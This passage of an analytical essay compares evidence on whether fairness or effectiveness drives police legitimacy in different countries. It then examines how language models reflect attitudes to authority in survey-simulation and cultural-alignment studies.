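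The reasoning behind community policing is also partly instrumental. Residents report a problem, the police deal with it, and residents then trust the police more and report more. This works only if the police get results. If villagers in Uganda attend three meetings about stolen goats and the police never look for the goats, the meetings may only confirm the villagers' low opinion of the police.

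Something like that may have happened in some places. EGAP reports that police adopted the practices inconsistently, and Blair and colleagues suggest that societies may need structural changes before such reforms can work. The trials show that these programmes failed as police forces carried them out, but not whether people would have cooperated more with officers who treated them fairly, or with officers who found the goats.

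### Taxes in 44 nations

Tax researchers have tested a similar pair of motives in many more countries. For *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*, Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019) ran the same experiment with 14,509 people on five continents. Participants read a scenario about a tax authority and said how they would deal with their taxes. The scenarios differed in how trustworthy and how powerful the authority was.

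In this research, a trusted authority is one that people see as benevolent and working for the common good, and a powerful authority is one that is good at catching tax evaders. Both trust and power made people more willing to pay tax and less inclined to cheat, and the effects were fairly stable across the 44 countries.

Trust in the authority had the most effect on voluntary compliance, where people pay because they think they should, and the authority's power had the most effect on enforced compliance, where they pay because they expect to get caught if they don't. These two kinds of compliance correspond roughly to the normative and instrumental accounts. Power increased voluntary compliance only when people also trusted the authority.

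Trust and power together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. In an invented example, people's intention to pay averages 4 out of 10 with neither, 6 with trust alone and 6 with power alone. Adding the two gains would give 8 with both, but the average might be only 7. One possible reason is that a person who already intends to pay in full can hardly become more honest.

The experiment avoids two problems with the police surveys. The researchers decided which scenario each participant read, so differences between the groups can't be due to temperament or past offences. They also varied trust and power in the same way in every country, so countries can't seem to differ merely because real services are more uneven in some than in others.

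However, the experiment can't separate fairness from results. Someone who reads that a tax office works for the common good might take this to mean that it treats people decently or that its revenue pays for roads and clinics, and could trust it for either reason. The stability of the result across countries therefore doesn't contradict the finding that South Africans and Americans give different weight to police effectiveness.

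Batrancea and colleagues also measured people's intentions to pay tax rather than their actual payments. A shopkeeper who says he would pay an imaginary tax office in full may still leave cash sales off his real return.

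## Why would effectiveness matter more in some countries?

South Africans give police effectiveness more weight than Americans do even when researchers ask both the same questions, so differences in measurement can't be the whole explanation. Jackson says that worries about crime, corruption and a historically oppressive state may make people less concerned about fair treatment. These are separate explanations with different implications.

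Effectiveness can come to matter more than fairness because people care more about results or because they care less about how officers treat them. In a hypothetical city, fairness has an effect of 0.5 on legitimacy and effectiveness has an effect of 0.3. A wave of burglaries might raise the effect of effectiveness to 0.6 without changing the effect of fairness. Alternatively, residents might grow so used to curt officers that the effect of fairness falls to 0.2. Effectiveness would have the larger effect in both cases, but training officers to be polite would still raise legitimacy in the first case and would achieve little in the second.

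### A minimum of protection

Tankebe suggested that Ghana's police had not yet reached a minimum level of effectiveness. On this view, people start to judge the police by their fairness only once they can take basic protection for granted. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that the police in Lahore have yet to establish a minimum level of effectiveness and honesty.

If a shopkeeper in Kumasi reports a break-in and no officers come, he never finds out whether they would have listened to him. If a patrol car does come, he is glad enough to put up with a rude sergeant. He may begin to mind the rudeness once the police come every time he calls.

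If the threshold explanation is right, better results should add a lot to a weak police force's legitimacy and very little to a good one's. Peacock (2018), in *Applying Tyler's Process-Based Model of Legitimacy in a Developing Country*, notes that violent crime fell in rich countries for nearly two decades around the turn of the century without improving the public's view of police legitimacy. That fits the explanation, although people may simply not have noticed the fall.

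Peacock also compared earlier studies by dividing each study's fairness coefficient by its effectiveness coefficient. The table lists the coefficients he collected and the resulting ratios.

| Country | Fairness | Effectiveness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.74 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| Sweden | 0.71 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| Ukraine | 0.62 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| Poland | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| Slovenia | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
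| Japan | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| Australia | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Ghana | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| Turkey | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| China | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| Pakistan | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

The richer countries mostly have the higher ratios, which fits the idea that effectiveness matters less once it reaches a minimum level. The pooled studies also found a stronger link between fairness and legitimacy in more developed countries, which is consistent with this explanation.

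But the order depends on which part of legitimacy each study measured. The figures for Pakistan are for trust, and for the duty to obey, the Lahore survey implies a ratio of about 1.5. In Japan, effectiveness predicted the duty to obey better than fairness did, so the ratio for duty there would be below 1. A ranking based on duty would therefore put Pakistan above Japan, even though Japan's police surely provide basic protection.

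### The Ukrainian test

Ukraine's place in the table also doesn't fit the threshold explanation. Peacock notes that the country scored worse than Ghana and China in international rankings of corruption and government effectiveness, so under that explanation Ukrainians should care mostly about results.

In the autumn of 2013, interviewers went door to door in three Ukrainian cities, Kamianets-Podilskyi, Lutsk and Nova Kakhovka, to collect data for an American-funded community policing programme. The programme stopped when the protests that overthrew President Yanukovych began. Peacock analysed 1,964 of the questionnaires. Legitimacy was almost four times as strongly associated with fairness as with effectiveness. Fairness also predicted whether people would report crimes or give the police information (0.30), but effectiveness did not.

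Ratings of fairness and effectiveness correlated at 0.79, so these results are less decisive than they look. Peacock suggests that where the police often ignore calls, turning up may count as fair treatment. A woman in Lutsk who says that officers respect citizens' rights may partly mean that they came when she called. The fairness score would then partly measure the basic protection that Tankebe had in mind.

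Peacock had also planned to ask about compliance with the law. In a trial run with about two dozen people, most refused to answer even the questions about littering and speeding, so he dropped the topic.

Neither trust in the police nor the duty to obey them predicted cooperation in Ukraine. Tankebe had earlier argued that legitimacy may not lead to cooperation in countries such as Ghana, because many people there feel more attached to their family, tribe or ethnic group than to the public good. Their opinion of the police therefore doesn't amount to a moral commitment to help the police. Peacock thinks something similar may be true of Ukraine, where patronage networks are often more powerful than officials. Someone whose car is stolen there may call a well-connected cousin before the police.

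Peacock used four questions based on the work of the political scientist Ronald Inglehart to test whether moral values influenced cooperation at all. Inglehart argued that people who grow up in safety and prosperity worry less about survival and care more about tolerance, rights and having a say. In the Ukrainian survey, people with these "self-expression" values were more willing to help the police. Fairness was the only other factor in the model that significantly predicted cooperation; fear of crime did not. Peacock concludes that Tankebe was right, since Ukrainians' values influenced their willingness to help but their trust in the police did not.

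The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Self-expression values correlated with cooperation at only 0.11, and the index of these values measures general priorities, not loyalty to relatives or patrons. Peacock also tested whether people with these values were more willing to cooperate, whereas Inglehart's argument implies they should give more weight to fairness.

### Police who serve someone else

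Another explanation is historical. Pakistan's elites kept a police force that the British had used mainly to protect colonial rule. People who think the police serve somebody else may want results as proof that this has changed, since an officer can treat them politely while still working for the landlord.

Ukraine's police kept some Soviet habits too. The size of the force was still classified in 2013, and when a new force replaced it in 2015, the new chief struggled to find out how many people the old force had employed.

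A history like this could also make people care more about fairness. Jackson and colleagues suggest that fair treatment may be particularly important in Pakistan because it shows that officers are holding back when they could abuse their power with little fear of punishment. Bačak and Apel's results from formerly communist countries are consistent with this, as is the Ukrainian survey, in which fairness mattered far more than effectiveness.

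Alienation can therefore explain people's distrust of the police more easily than their concern with results. If alienation makes fairness matter more in Ukraine and effectiveness matter more in Pakistan, something else must explain why the two countries differ.

Peacock describes surveys of students in Poland and Slovenia that suggest the same. Both countries were communist until about 1990 and are now fairly rich. Slovenian students who saw the police as legitimate were more willing to cooperate with them. Among the Polish students, effectiveness predicted cooperation, but neither fairness nor legitimacy did. The countries' shared communist past can't explain this difference.

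Germany would allow a better test. According to Bačak and Apel, the eastern police soon came to resemble the western police after reunification. So older people in Leipzig and Hanover have lived under similar police for decades, but they grew up under very different ones. If memories of repression shape what people want from the police, the two groups should still want different things, and their grandchildren should differ less.

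### Crime and rocket fire

Frightened people may just want the police to be effective. Jonathan-Zamir and Weisburd (2013), in *The Effects of Security Threats on Antecedents of Police Legitimacy*, tested this idea in Israel by comparing people in Sderot, a town near Gaza that was under rocket attack, with people in other communities that faced no specific threat at the time. They expected Sderot residents to give more weight to police performance and less to fairness.

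Only half of this turned out to be true. Performance did matter more in Sderot, but fairness mattered no less there than elsewhere and was the main source of police legitimacy in both places.

This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the same national police force serves all of these towns. But the rockets didn't hit towns at random, so Sderot may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the threat. Police officers also can't stop rockets, so when residents of Sderot think about police performance, they may have in mind how fast officers reach a damaged house, while a man in Johannesburg thinks about armed robbery.

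Effectiveness also became more important relative to fairness in Sderot, but it did not come to matter more than fairness. Threat could explain the South African results only if crime there had a stronger effect than rocket fire had in Sderot, or if South Africans already gave effectiveness more weight for some other reason.

Crime victims show a similar pattern. *Reducing the gap in perceptions of legitimacy of victims and non-victims*, a research summary from the National Initiative, an American project on trust in the police, reports that fairness has a similar effect on victims and non-victims, but that police performance matters much more to victims.

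If that is true in general, effectiveness would look more important in a city with many victims, even if people everywhere reacted to crime in the same way. Recent victims made up 53% of the Accra sample, compared with 23% in Britain. Suppose, using invented figures, that in both places effectiveness has an effect of 0.4 on legitimacy among victims and 0.1 among everyone else. The average effect would be 0.53 × 0.4 + 0.47 × 0.1 = 0.26 in Accra and 0.23 × 0.4 + 0.77 × 0.1 = 0.17 in Britain. Effectiveness would then appear to matter about 50% more in Accra than in Britain.

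The survey in Trinidad and Tobago can't show whether this happens, because the researchers interviewed only victims.

Danger can also change how much people trust the police. Södertörn University's *New study shows how war affects trust in the Ukrainian police* (2026) describes surveys from 2015 to 2024. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainians' trust in the police was around one or two on a five-point scale. It rose to about 3.65 afterwards, but had almost returned to its old level by 2024. Tony Mickelsson Blomqvist, who led the research, calls the rise an emotional response from people who hope that institutions will cope. The Israeli comparison suggests that a longer-lasting threat can change what people base their judgement on, but a sudden one may raise opinions of the police regardless of what officers do.

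### Belonging to the group

If politeness matters because it shows people that they belong, as Tyler and Lind argue, it should matter less to anyone who doesn't care about belonging to the group the police represent.

A man who comes to Norway for two years to work on an oil platform may not mind much whether the police see him as a full member of Norwegian society, since he doesn't see himself as one. But he would still want them to find his van if it were stolen. People in Lahore who see the police as servants of the elite might feel the same way in their own city.

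The 30-country study fits this explanation, because fairness mattered most where people widely saw the police as fair and inclusive. The New York surveys fit it less well. The general pattern was the same among African Americans as among white and Hispanic New Yorkers, although one might expect African Americans to give fairness less weight if many feel that the police represent somebody else. They may still identify strongly with the country or the city while thinking that the police treat them as outsiders, in which case disrespect could hurt more.

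In *Procedural Justice, Minorities, and Religiosity*, Factor, Castillo and Rattner (2014) surveyed 1,216 Jews and Arabs in Israel, where many people have reason to feel that the state isn't theirs. They found general support for procedural justice theory. Arabs saw the social order as less legitimate than Jews did, as did highly religious Jews compared with other Jews. These differences in perceived legitimacy aren't enough to support the identity explanation, which implies that fairness has a weaker effect on people who don't feel they belong.

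Another reason for caution is that identity accounted for only a small part of the effect of fairness on legitimacy in the pooled studies. For identity to explain why fairness matters less in some countries, its influence there would have to be much stronger than it is in Britain and Australia.

### Accepting unequal power

Cultural explanations usually rely on power distance, a concept from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Power distance is the extent to which people see inequality between those with and without formal power as natural or even desirable. The argument is that people resent being denied a voice mainly when they think they are entitled to one. An employee who believes that bosses should make decisions and workers should carry them out has less reason to resent having no say.

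*Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) summarises two sets of research on this by Tyler, Lind and the psychologist Yuen Huo. In the first, people from several cultures rated the fairness of a real or imagined dispute with another person. People who felt they had a voice rated the dispute as fairer, and the link was equally strong in cultures with low and high power distance.

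The second set produced a different result. In three of its studies, people from various cultures described a dispute in which a third party with authority had intervened. Good treatment by the third party increased support for that person and the decision more among people who were less accepting of unequal power. A fourth study, of ethnic groups in the United States, found the same pattern in willingness to accept the decision.

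The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the first concerned what people consider fair and the second whether they support an authority. People who accept hierarchy may agree that a judge who won't listen is unfair and still think they should follow the ruling.

None of these studies controlled how much voice people had, so Brockner and colleagues ran experiments that did. They asked students to imagine working for a company in upheaval, under a new manager. In one version, the manager repeatedly asked employees for their views before deciding. In the other, the manager made the decisions alone and announced them. The students then rated how committed they would feel to the company.

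| Students | Scale | Not consulted | Consulted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, first experiment | 1 to 5 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| Americans, second experiment | 1 to 7 | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexicans | 1 to 7 | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

All the students were more committed when a manager consulted them, but consultation made the most difference to the Americans, who scored lower on power distance than the Chinese and Mexicans. The three groups liked having a say about the same amount, and the gap came almost entirely from the Chinese and Mexicans being more willing to tolerate a manager who didn't consult them.

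The Chinese students also noticed the lack of voice less. When asked whether the manager who consulted nobody tried to involve them in decisions, they gave an average rating of 2.90 out of 5, compared with 1.60 for the Americans. When the researchers compared students who perceived the same amount of voice, the Chinese still reacted less strongly than the Americans, but the difference between Mexicans and Americans was no longer statistically significant. Drivers in Accra or Lahore may likewise see an officer who doesn't let them explain as ordinary rather than unfair.

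In the next study, Brockner and colleagues asked 244 German and 206 Hong Kong students to recall a recent conflict with another person. The correlation between having had a voice and satisfaction was 0.70 among the Germans and 0.50 among the Hong Kong students, who scored higher on power distance.

In all three studies, nationality had no detectable effect on people's reactions once the researchers controlled for their beliefs about power. Those beliefs still mattered in the second and third studies. In the first, neither nationality nor beliefs had a significant effect when both were in the model, perhaps because answers to the four questions about power distance were very weakly correlated with one another within each country.

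In the last study, researchers surveyed 253 employees of a large drug manufacturer in Guangzhou, China, and asked their supervisors to rate their work. Among employees who were less accepting of unequal power, having a say correlated with commitment to the company (0.38), job satisfaction (0.35), intention to stay (0.27) and job performance (0.21). Among the rest, none of these correlations was higher than 0.08. The difference for performance was only marginally significant, but performance was the only outcome rated by supervisors rather than reported by the employees themselves.

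Power distance could therefore make fairness matter less without making effectiveness matter more, which is the reverse of what happened in Sderot. However, the effects of nationality were small, adding 1 to 3 percentage points to the variation the researchers could explain. Citizens also can't choose another police force the way a disappointed employee can look for another job.

Voice is also only one part of fairness. People who accept hierarchy may care more about whether an authority applies its rules consistently. Two studies in *Voice or Consistency* compared the importance of voice and consistency, partly because such people tend to prefer strictly organised structures. If they do care more about consistency, a survey mainly about whether officers listen would understate how much fairness matters to them.

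The South Korean students put fairness first despite their country's relatively high power distance, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the idea to whole countries.

### Culture or institutions?

In the threshold, alienation and threat explanations, the cause is the police and people's living conditions, while in those based on power distance and Inglehart's values, it is what people have learned to expect and want. The group identity explanation could be of either kind, since people may feel excluded because of how the police behave or because of older ethnic divisions.

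Each explanation also implies that certain people within a single country should give effectiveness more weight relative to fairness.

| Explanation | Main cause | Who should give effectiveness relatively more weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Institutions | People whose neighbourhoods the police serve badly |
| Alienation | Institutions | Groups that the police used to repress |
| Threat | Conditions | Crime victims and people in dangerous places |
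| Group identity | Either | People who don't feel part of the group the police represent |
| Power distance | Culture | People who accept hierarchy, wherever they live |
| Survival values | Culture | People who grew up in hardship, even if they are safe now |

Differences within a country count against explanations based on national culture. Performance mattered more in Sderot than in quieter Israeli towns, and national culture can't explain this because people in all these towns belong to the same nation. The differences between neighbourhoods in Trinidad and Tobago pose the same problem.

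Institutional explanations don't rule out culture, if culture means beliefs that can differ between neighbours. The employees in Guangzhou shared a country, a city and a company, but their reactions to having a say depended on their beliefs about power. Institutions can't easily explain that, though some employees may have had worse supervisors than others. So it is misleading to say that "the Chinese" care less about being heard. Surveys of managers in Shanghai and farmers in Gansu could give opposite answers if the two groups differ in how far they accept hierarchy.

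Most differences within a country are hard to interpret because the groups in the table overlap. Ravi, for example, has many migrants from the countryside, and its residents felt less safe than people in the other parts of Lahore that Tankebe and Asif surveyed. Someone there may live with bad policing and high crime, feel like an outsider in the city, and have grown up in hardship. If such people care mostly about results, any of these could be the reason.

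People who move to another country deal with different police, but they still grew up in the old country. The Ghanaian immigrants in the United States still gave effectiveness great weight, which counts against the simplest version of the threshold explanation, that people start to care more about fairness as soon as the police protect them.

The immigrants may have brought values with them, as Inglehart would expect. They may also have kept expectations formed by their experience of Ghana's police, in which case the cause would still be an institution. Or they may not yet have felt American enough to care what an American officer's treatment of them implied about their standing.

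These possibilities differ in how long the immigrants' concern for results should last. Expectations about the police should fade after some years of dealing with better officers. A sense of belonging should grow with citizenship and ties to the new country. Values formed in childhood should change little in the immigrants, but their American-born children, who grew up in greater safety, should care more about fairness than their parents do.

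## Whose attitudes to authority do language models learn from text?

The American-born daughter of Ghanaian immigrants learns what to expect of the police from her parents and the officers she meets, whereas a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mostly from text.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. If writers often mention a bribe after describing an officer at a checkpoint in Lagos waving a minibus to the side of the road, the model will predict better by making a bribe more likely in Lagos than in Oslo. It can learn this association without being told what Nigerians think of their police. Developers then have people compare pairs of answers, and train the model further to make the kind they prefer more likely. If people prefer answers that counsel respect for the law, the model will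 produce more of those, whatever the original text contained.

A model could learn several things about authority from text. Suppose someone asks it whether people should obey a police officer whose decision they think is wrong. The model may have learned the reasons people give for obeying, such as respect for the police or fear of being locked up. It may have learned how opinion differs between countries, for example that most people in Lahore would reject a duty to obey. It may also have a default answer that it gives when nobody mentions a country. A model could correctly predict how people in Lahore would answer and still advise a user there to obey the officer.

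### Whose text is it?

On 15 August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These figures count websites rather than words, and cover only sites whose language W3Techs knows.

Training text has a similar slant. Developers have built many training sets from Common Crawl's copies of the web, including those for Google's T5 models and Abu Dhabi's Falcon models. Common Crawl acknowledges an "overrepresentation of English-language content" and started a project in December 2024 to correct it. In one of its 2026 crawls, 122 languages each accounted for less than 0.1% of pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* adds up the speakers of these languages, but the total is rough because it has speaker figures for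 only seven of them.

The slant matters because the normative account has its strongest support in the United States and Britain. If most of the text a model learns from about the police was written there, the model could learn that people mind a rude officer more than a slow one, and apply this to people in Accra.

Language is only a rough guide to whose views the text contains. Newspapers in Ghana, South Africa and Pakistan, for example, publish in English. Developers also filter their text and change the mix, so a language's share of the web isn't its share of a model's training text.

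### Trust in the police and the courts

Some researchers use models to simulate survey respondents, which is called silicon sampling. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this on the eleventh round of the European Social Survey with two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Wang drew 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries and gave the models 20 characteristics of each person, such as country, age, education and income. The models answered 42 of the survey's questions as that person.

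Qwen, the better of the two models, did unusually well on trust. Its national averages for trust in the police, the legal system and parliament each correlated at about 0.80 with the real ones, compared with 0.44 for the typical question.

A high correlation means the model ranked the countries in roughly the right order, but its averages can still be wrong. Suppose real trust in the police averages 8 out of 10 in one country, 6 in a second and 4 in a third, and a model gives 7.5, 7.0 and 6.5. The correlation is perfect, but the model overestimates trust in the third country's police by 2.5 points. Qwen similarly understated the differences between countries. Across all the questions, its national averages varied only about a quarter as much as the real ones. Averaging the real answers from a country's neighbours, without a language model, ranked countries about as well as Qwen did and came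 much closer to the real averages.

Qwen was also almost useless for predicting individuals. Within a country, the typical correlation between a simulated person's answers and the real person's was below 0.03, whereas a simple statistical model using five demographic characteristics reached 0.21. This is a serious limitation here, because surveys distinguish the normative account from the instrumental one by comparing people within a country. A model can rank Finland above Bulgaria on trust in the police without any information about whether Finns trust officers because they treat people well or because they get results.

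Larger models also have trouble with questions about trust. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 countries. It combines 13 of the questions into an index of institutional trust. These include the questions about confidence in the police and the courts, which also appear in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026).

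OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed most clearly on the index. When the researchers asked it how someone from a given country would answer, it greatly overstated how far trust in India exceeds the world average. It also missed the very high trust that people in China report and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle.

The Chinese result is hard to judge. The list experiments in China suggest that people overstate their trust in the government when asked directly, as they are in the World Values Survey. A model that puts Chinese trust lower than the survey does could be closer to private opinion, or it could be wrong about both.

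The two studies don't really conflict, since Wang studied almost only European countries, while Wedgwood and colleagues studied countries ranging from Kenya to Argentina. Wang suggests that models reproduce what people publicly say about a country better than what its residents say about themselves. Journalists and researchers write a lot about which European countries have high trust in institutions. If Wang is right, a model should do worse for Ghana, because less has been written about trust there.

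### Statements about obedience

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 language models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States with statements from 15 questionnaires that psychologists use to measure authoritarian attitudes. The prompts named no country. One component of these attitudes is authoritarian submission, a readiness to accept authority and comply with it.

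All the models endorsed a substantial share of the authoritarian statements. When they could answer in their own words, the share ranged from about 15% for YandexGPT 5 Lite to 79% for GigaChat. Both models are Russian, which illustrates the researchers' finding that a model's country of origin doesn't predict how authoritarian its answers are. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 4% to 34% for YandexGPT 5 Lite and 52% to 100% for GigaChat.

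Authoritarian views were much rarer when the researchers gave the models realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement on a political issue. Submission was the most common authoritarian component in that writing.

The researchers also compared an untuned version of Olmo 3, an open American model, with three tuned versions. The tuned versions agreed with more authoritarian statements in multiple-choice tests but expressed fewer authoritarian views in the realistic tasks, where the untuned model had already expressed few. Results from one family of models can't establish what tuning does in general, but they show that a model's default attitudes need not come directly from its training text.

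Authoritarian submission differs from legitimacy. A woman who respects her local police because they are fair may still refuse to obey an order she thinks is wrong. Einwiller and colleagues would count her refusal as non-authoritarian, but it would count as a low sense of duty on the European questions about the duty to obey.

### Which countries do the defaults resemble?

Two early studies, both from 2023, compared language models with human populations. In "Which Humans?", Atari and colleagues gave models standard psychological measures. The models' answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, according to Daryani, Bogen and Daepp in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026). In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set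 of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, and also found that models' default answers were closer to some countries' opinions than to others'.

In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with data from 107 countries and territories. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map, which Tao and colleagues attributed to the training data.

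Newer models still lean the same way. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the 50,116 respondents to the eleventh European Social Survey. They asked each model every question 20 times in English, without naming a country, and used the most common answer. The questions covered whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, but not trust in the police or the courts.

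They measured similarity by dividing the gap between a model's answer and a person's by the number of answer options, then subtracting the result from 1. If a model answers 4 on a five-point scale and a woman in Sofia answers 2, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Her overall similarity to the model is her average score across the questions, and the country's is the average across its people.

On average, the models' answers were most similar to those of people in Sweden and least similar to those of people in Bulgaria. Similarity was generally high for the Nordic and central European countries and low for some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09, or a little under half a point per question on a five-point scale. It barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences in the countries' social make-up. Within countries, the models' answers were closer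 to those of richer and better educated people.

This is some evidence that the models' default attitudes are closer to those in places where procedural justice theory works well, since fairness matters most to police legitimacy in countries whose police have a good reputation. The evidence is indirect, because the score combines questions about obedience with questions about climate change and the rights of gay couples, so a model could agree with Swedes about adoption but disagree with them about the police.

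The score also favors models that choose middle answers. A model that always picks the middle of a five-point scale is never more than two points from anyone's answer, so it can't score below 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall similarity of the ten models (0.75), but it tended to choose the middle, so its high score doesn't mean it represents Europeans best.

Tuning may have contributed to the social slant. Wang cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models tuned on human feedback expressed opinions closest to those of wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans.

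### What happens when the question names a country?

A model that answers like a Swede by default may still have learned how Iranians differ from Swedes. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Tao and colleagues' study, telling the later GPT versions to answer as someone from a particular country made their answers match that country's more closely for 71% to 81% of countries.

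Daryani and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They covered 40 countries, among them Pakistan and China but not Ghana or South Africa. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer, then placed the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One of the map's two scales partly reflects how important people consider obedience.

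When the question named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24. For comparison, the average distance between a country and the centre of the map was 0.40. The models placed Iran most accurately (0.09) and Thailand least accurately (0.40). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst, so a model's answers about East Asia may be a poor guide to the Japanese and South Korean results on police legitimacy.

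The models' answers were also out of date. For countries whose values had shifted, they best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and naming the year of the latest survey hardly helped. If the lag extends to views of the police, Ukraine would be especially difficult, because trust in its police rose and fell sharply after the 2022 invasion.

The wording of the request also matters. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four ways of asking, each in a language used for the country's survey interviews. They measured the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the spread of real answers. The baseline was the model's answer in English with no country named. The table shows how much each method narrowed the gap, with negative figures where it widened.

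| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in another language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User says where he or she is from | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model predicts how someone from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

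Changing only the language of the question changed many answers but mostly didn't bring them closer to those of the people who speak it, so a question in Arabic doesn't get the answer a Jordanian would give. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. It narrowed GPT-5.4's gap by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the spread of answers across a whole population. If 62% of Kenyans say yes to a question and 38% say no, even a model that correctly picks "yes" has a gap of 0.38.

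Naming the country improved predictions most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. The models' default answers were already closer to the second group, so there was less to correct. Qwen's answers for all three of those countries got worse. The gains were largest on religion and tended to be small or negative on trust in institutions, fair elections and holding corrupt officials to account, which are the topics closest to legitimacy.

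### Does the training text explain the lean?

If English text causes the lean towards Western values, models built for other languages should show less of it. There is little good evidence that they do. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models, including four from China and one trained further on Arabic. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and all ten, including the four Chinese ones, fell in its self-expressive half. The Arabic model could not be placed because it repeatedly refused to answer a question about national pride.

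Wedgwood and colleagues similarly found that Jais, a model built for Arabic, was worse than all four general models at predicting answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Airavata, built for Hindi, did about as well as Claude on India but worse than the other three general models.

Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the lean may have more to do with the survey method than with the training text, since they questioned every model in English. Wedgwood and colleagues' language test makes this less convincing, because asking in the local language didn't fix the problem. The specialised models don't refute the training-text explanation either, because they are much smaller than the leading general models, and a model built for Arabic may still have learned a great deal from English. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models on different mixes of text.

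### Unstable answers

Nguyen and Ahmad mainly object that a model's answers are often too unstable to give it a meaningful position. They asked each model ten survey questions with different random seeds, which vary the output for the same prompt, and with 30 different sets of instructions. They added the variation across seeds to the variation across instructions and divided the sum by how much the models differed from one another.

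Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale typically vary by 0.5 when the researchers repeat the question and by 1.0 when they change the instructions, while the models' averages differ by 1.2. The two sources of noise add up to 1.5, which is 1.25 times the difference between models. Noise exceeded the differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). Just making the instructions friendlier or more combative could move a model about as far on the map as the distance between two countries.

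The question about respect for authority did better than most. As worded in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), it asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad or neither. Its typical ratio was 0.42, the second lowest of the ten, but noise still exceeded the differences between models for a third of the models.

The format of the answers can distort the results even more. Wang found that Qwen ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. On ten of these, a higher number means less of something, as on a scale from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"). Wang had given the model only the numbers. When Wang explained what each end of the scale meant, naming the country improved the ranking on most of these questions instead of worsening it. The trust questions didn't have this problem because higher numbers on them mean more trust.

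One reply is to question the models repeatedly and average the results. Daryani and colleagues asked the models for the full spread of answers ten times. They cite Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), who reworded their prompts and found that the resulting spreads correlated at more than 0.96 with the originals. Wightman and colleagues found that their similarity scores changed when they resampled the models' answers, but the differences between countries stayed much the same.

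Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio is also a strict test for some purposes, because it compares noise with the differences between models. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Swedish answer, those differences would be tiny and the ratio high, even though every model was clearly far from Bulgaria. The results are a good reason to distrust a claim that one model is more Swedish than another, but a weaker reason to doubt the models' shared lean toward Sweden, which Nguyen and Ahmad themselves found.

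### Knowledge or stereotype?

A model that gives different answers for Finland and Bulgaria may have learned how Finns and Bulgarians differ, or only what other people say about them. Terracciano and colleagues (2005), whom Wang cites, found that people broadly agree on a nation's typical character, but that this shared view doesn't match the personalities its members report. Wang also cites Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), who gave models a nationality and asked them to rate other nations. The models favoured Western Europe over Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa.

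Wang tested how much the country's name contributes by varying the details in each person's description. With only age and sex, simulated and real national averages were typically unrelated (a correlation of −0.03). Adding the country raised the correlation to 0.52, and the country's name alone worked just as well. Adding income, education and politics brought no consistent improvement, although real people's answers depend on them. When Wang assigned each person the wrong country, the results matched the person's real country less well than when no country was given.

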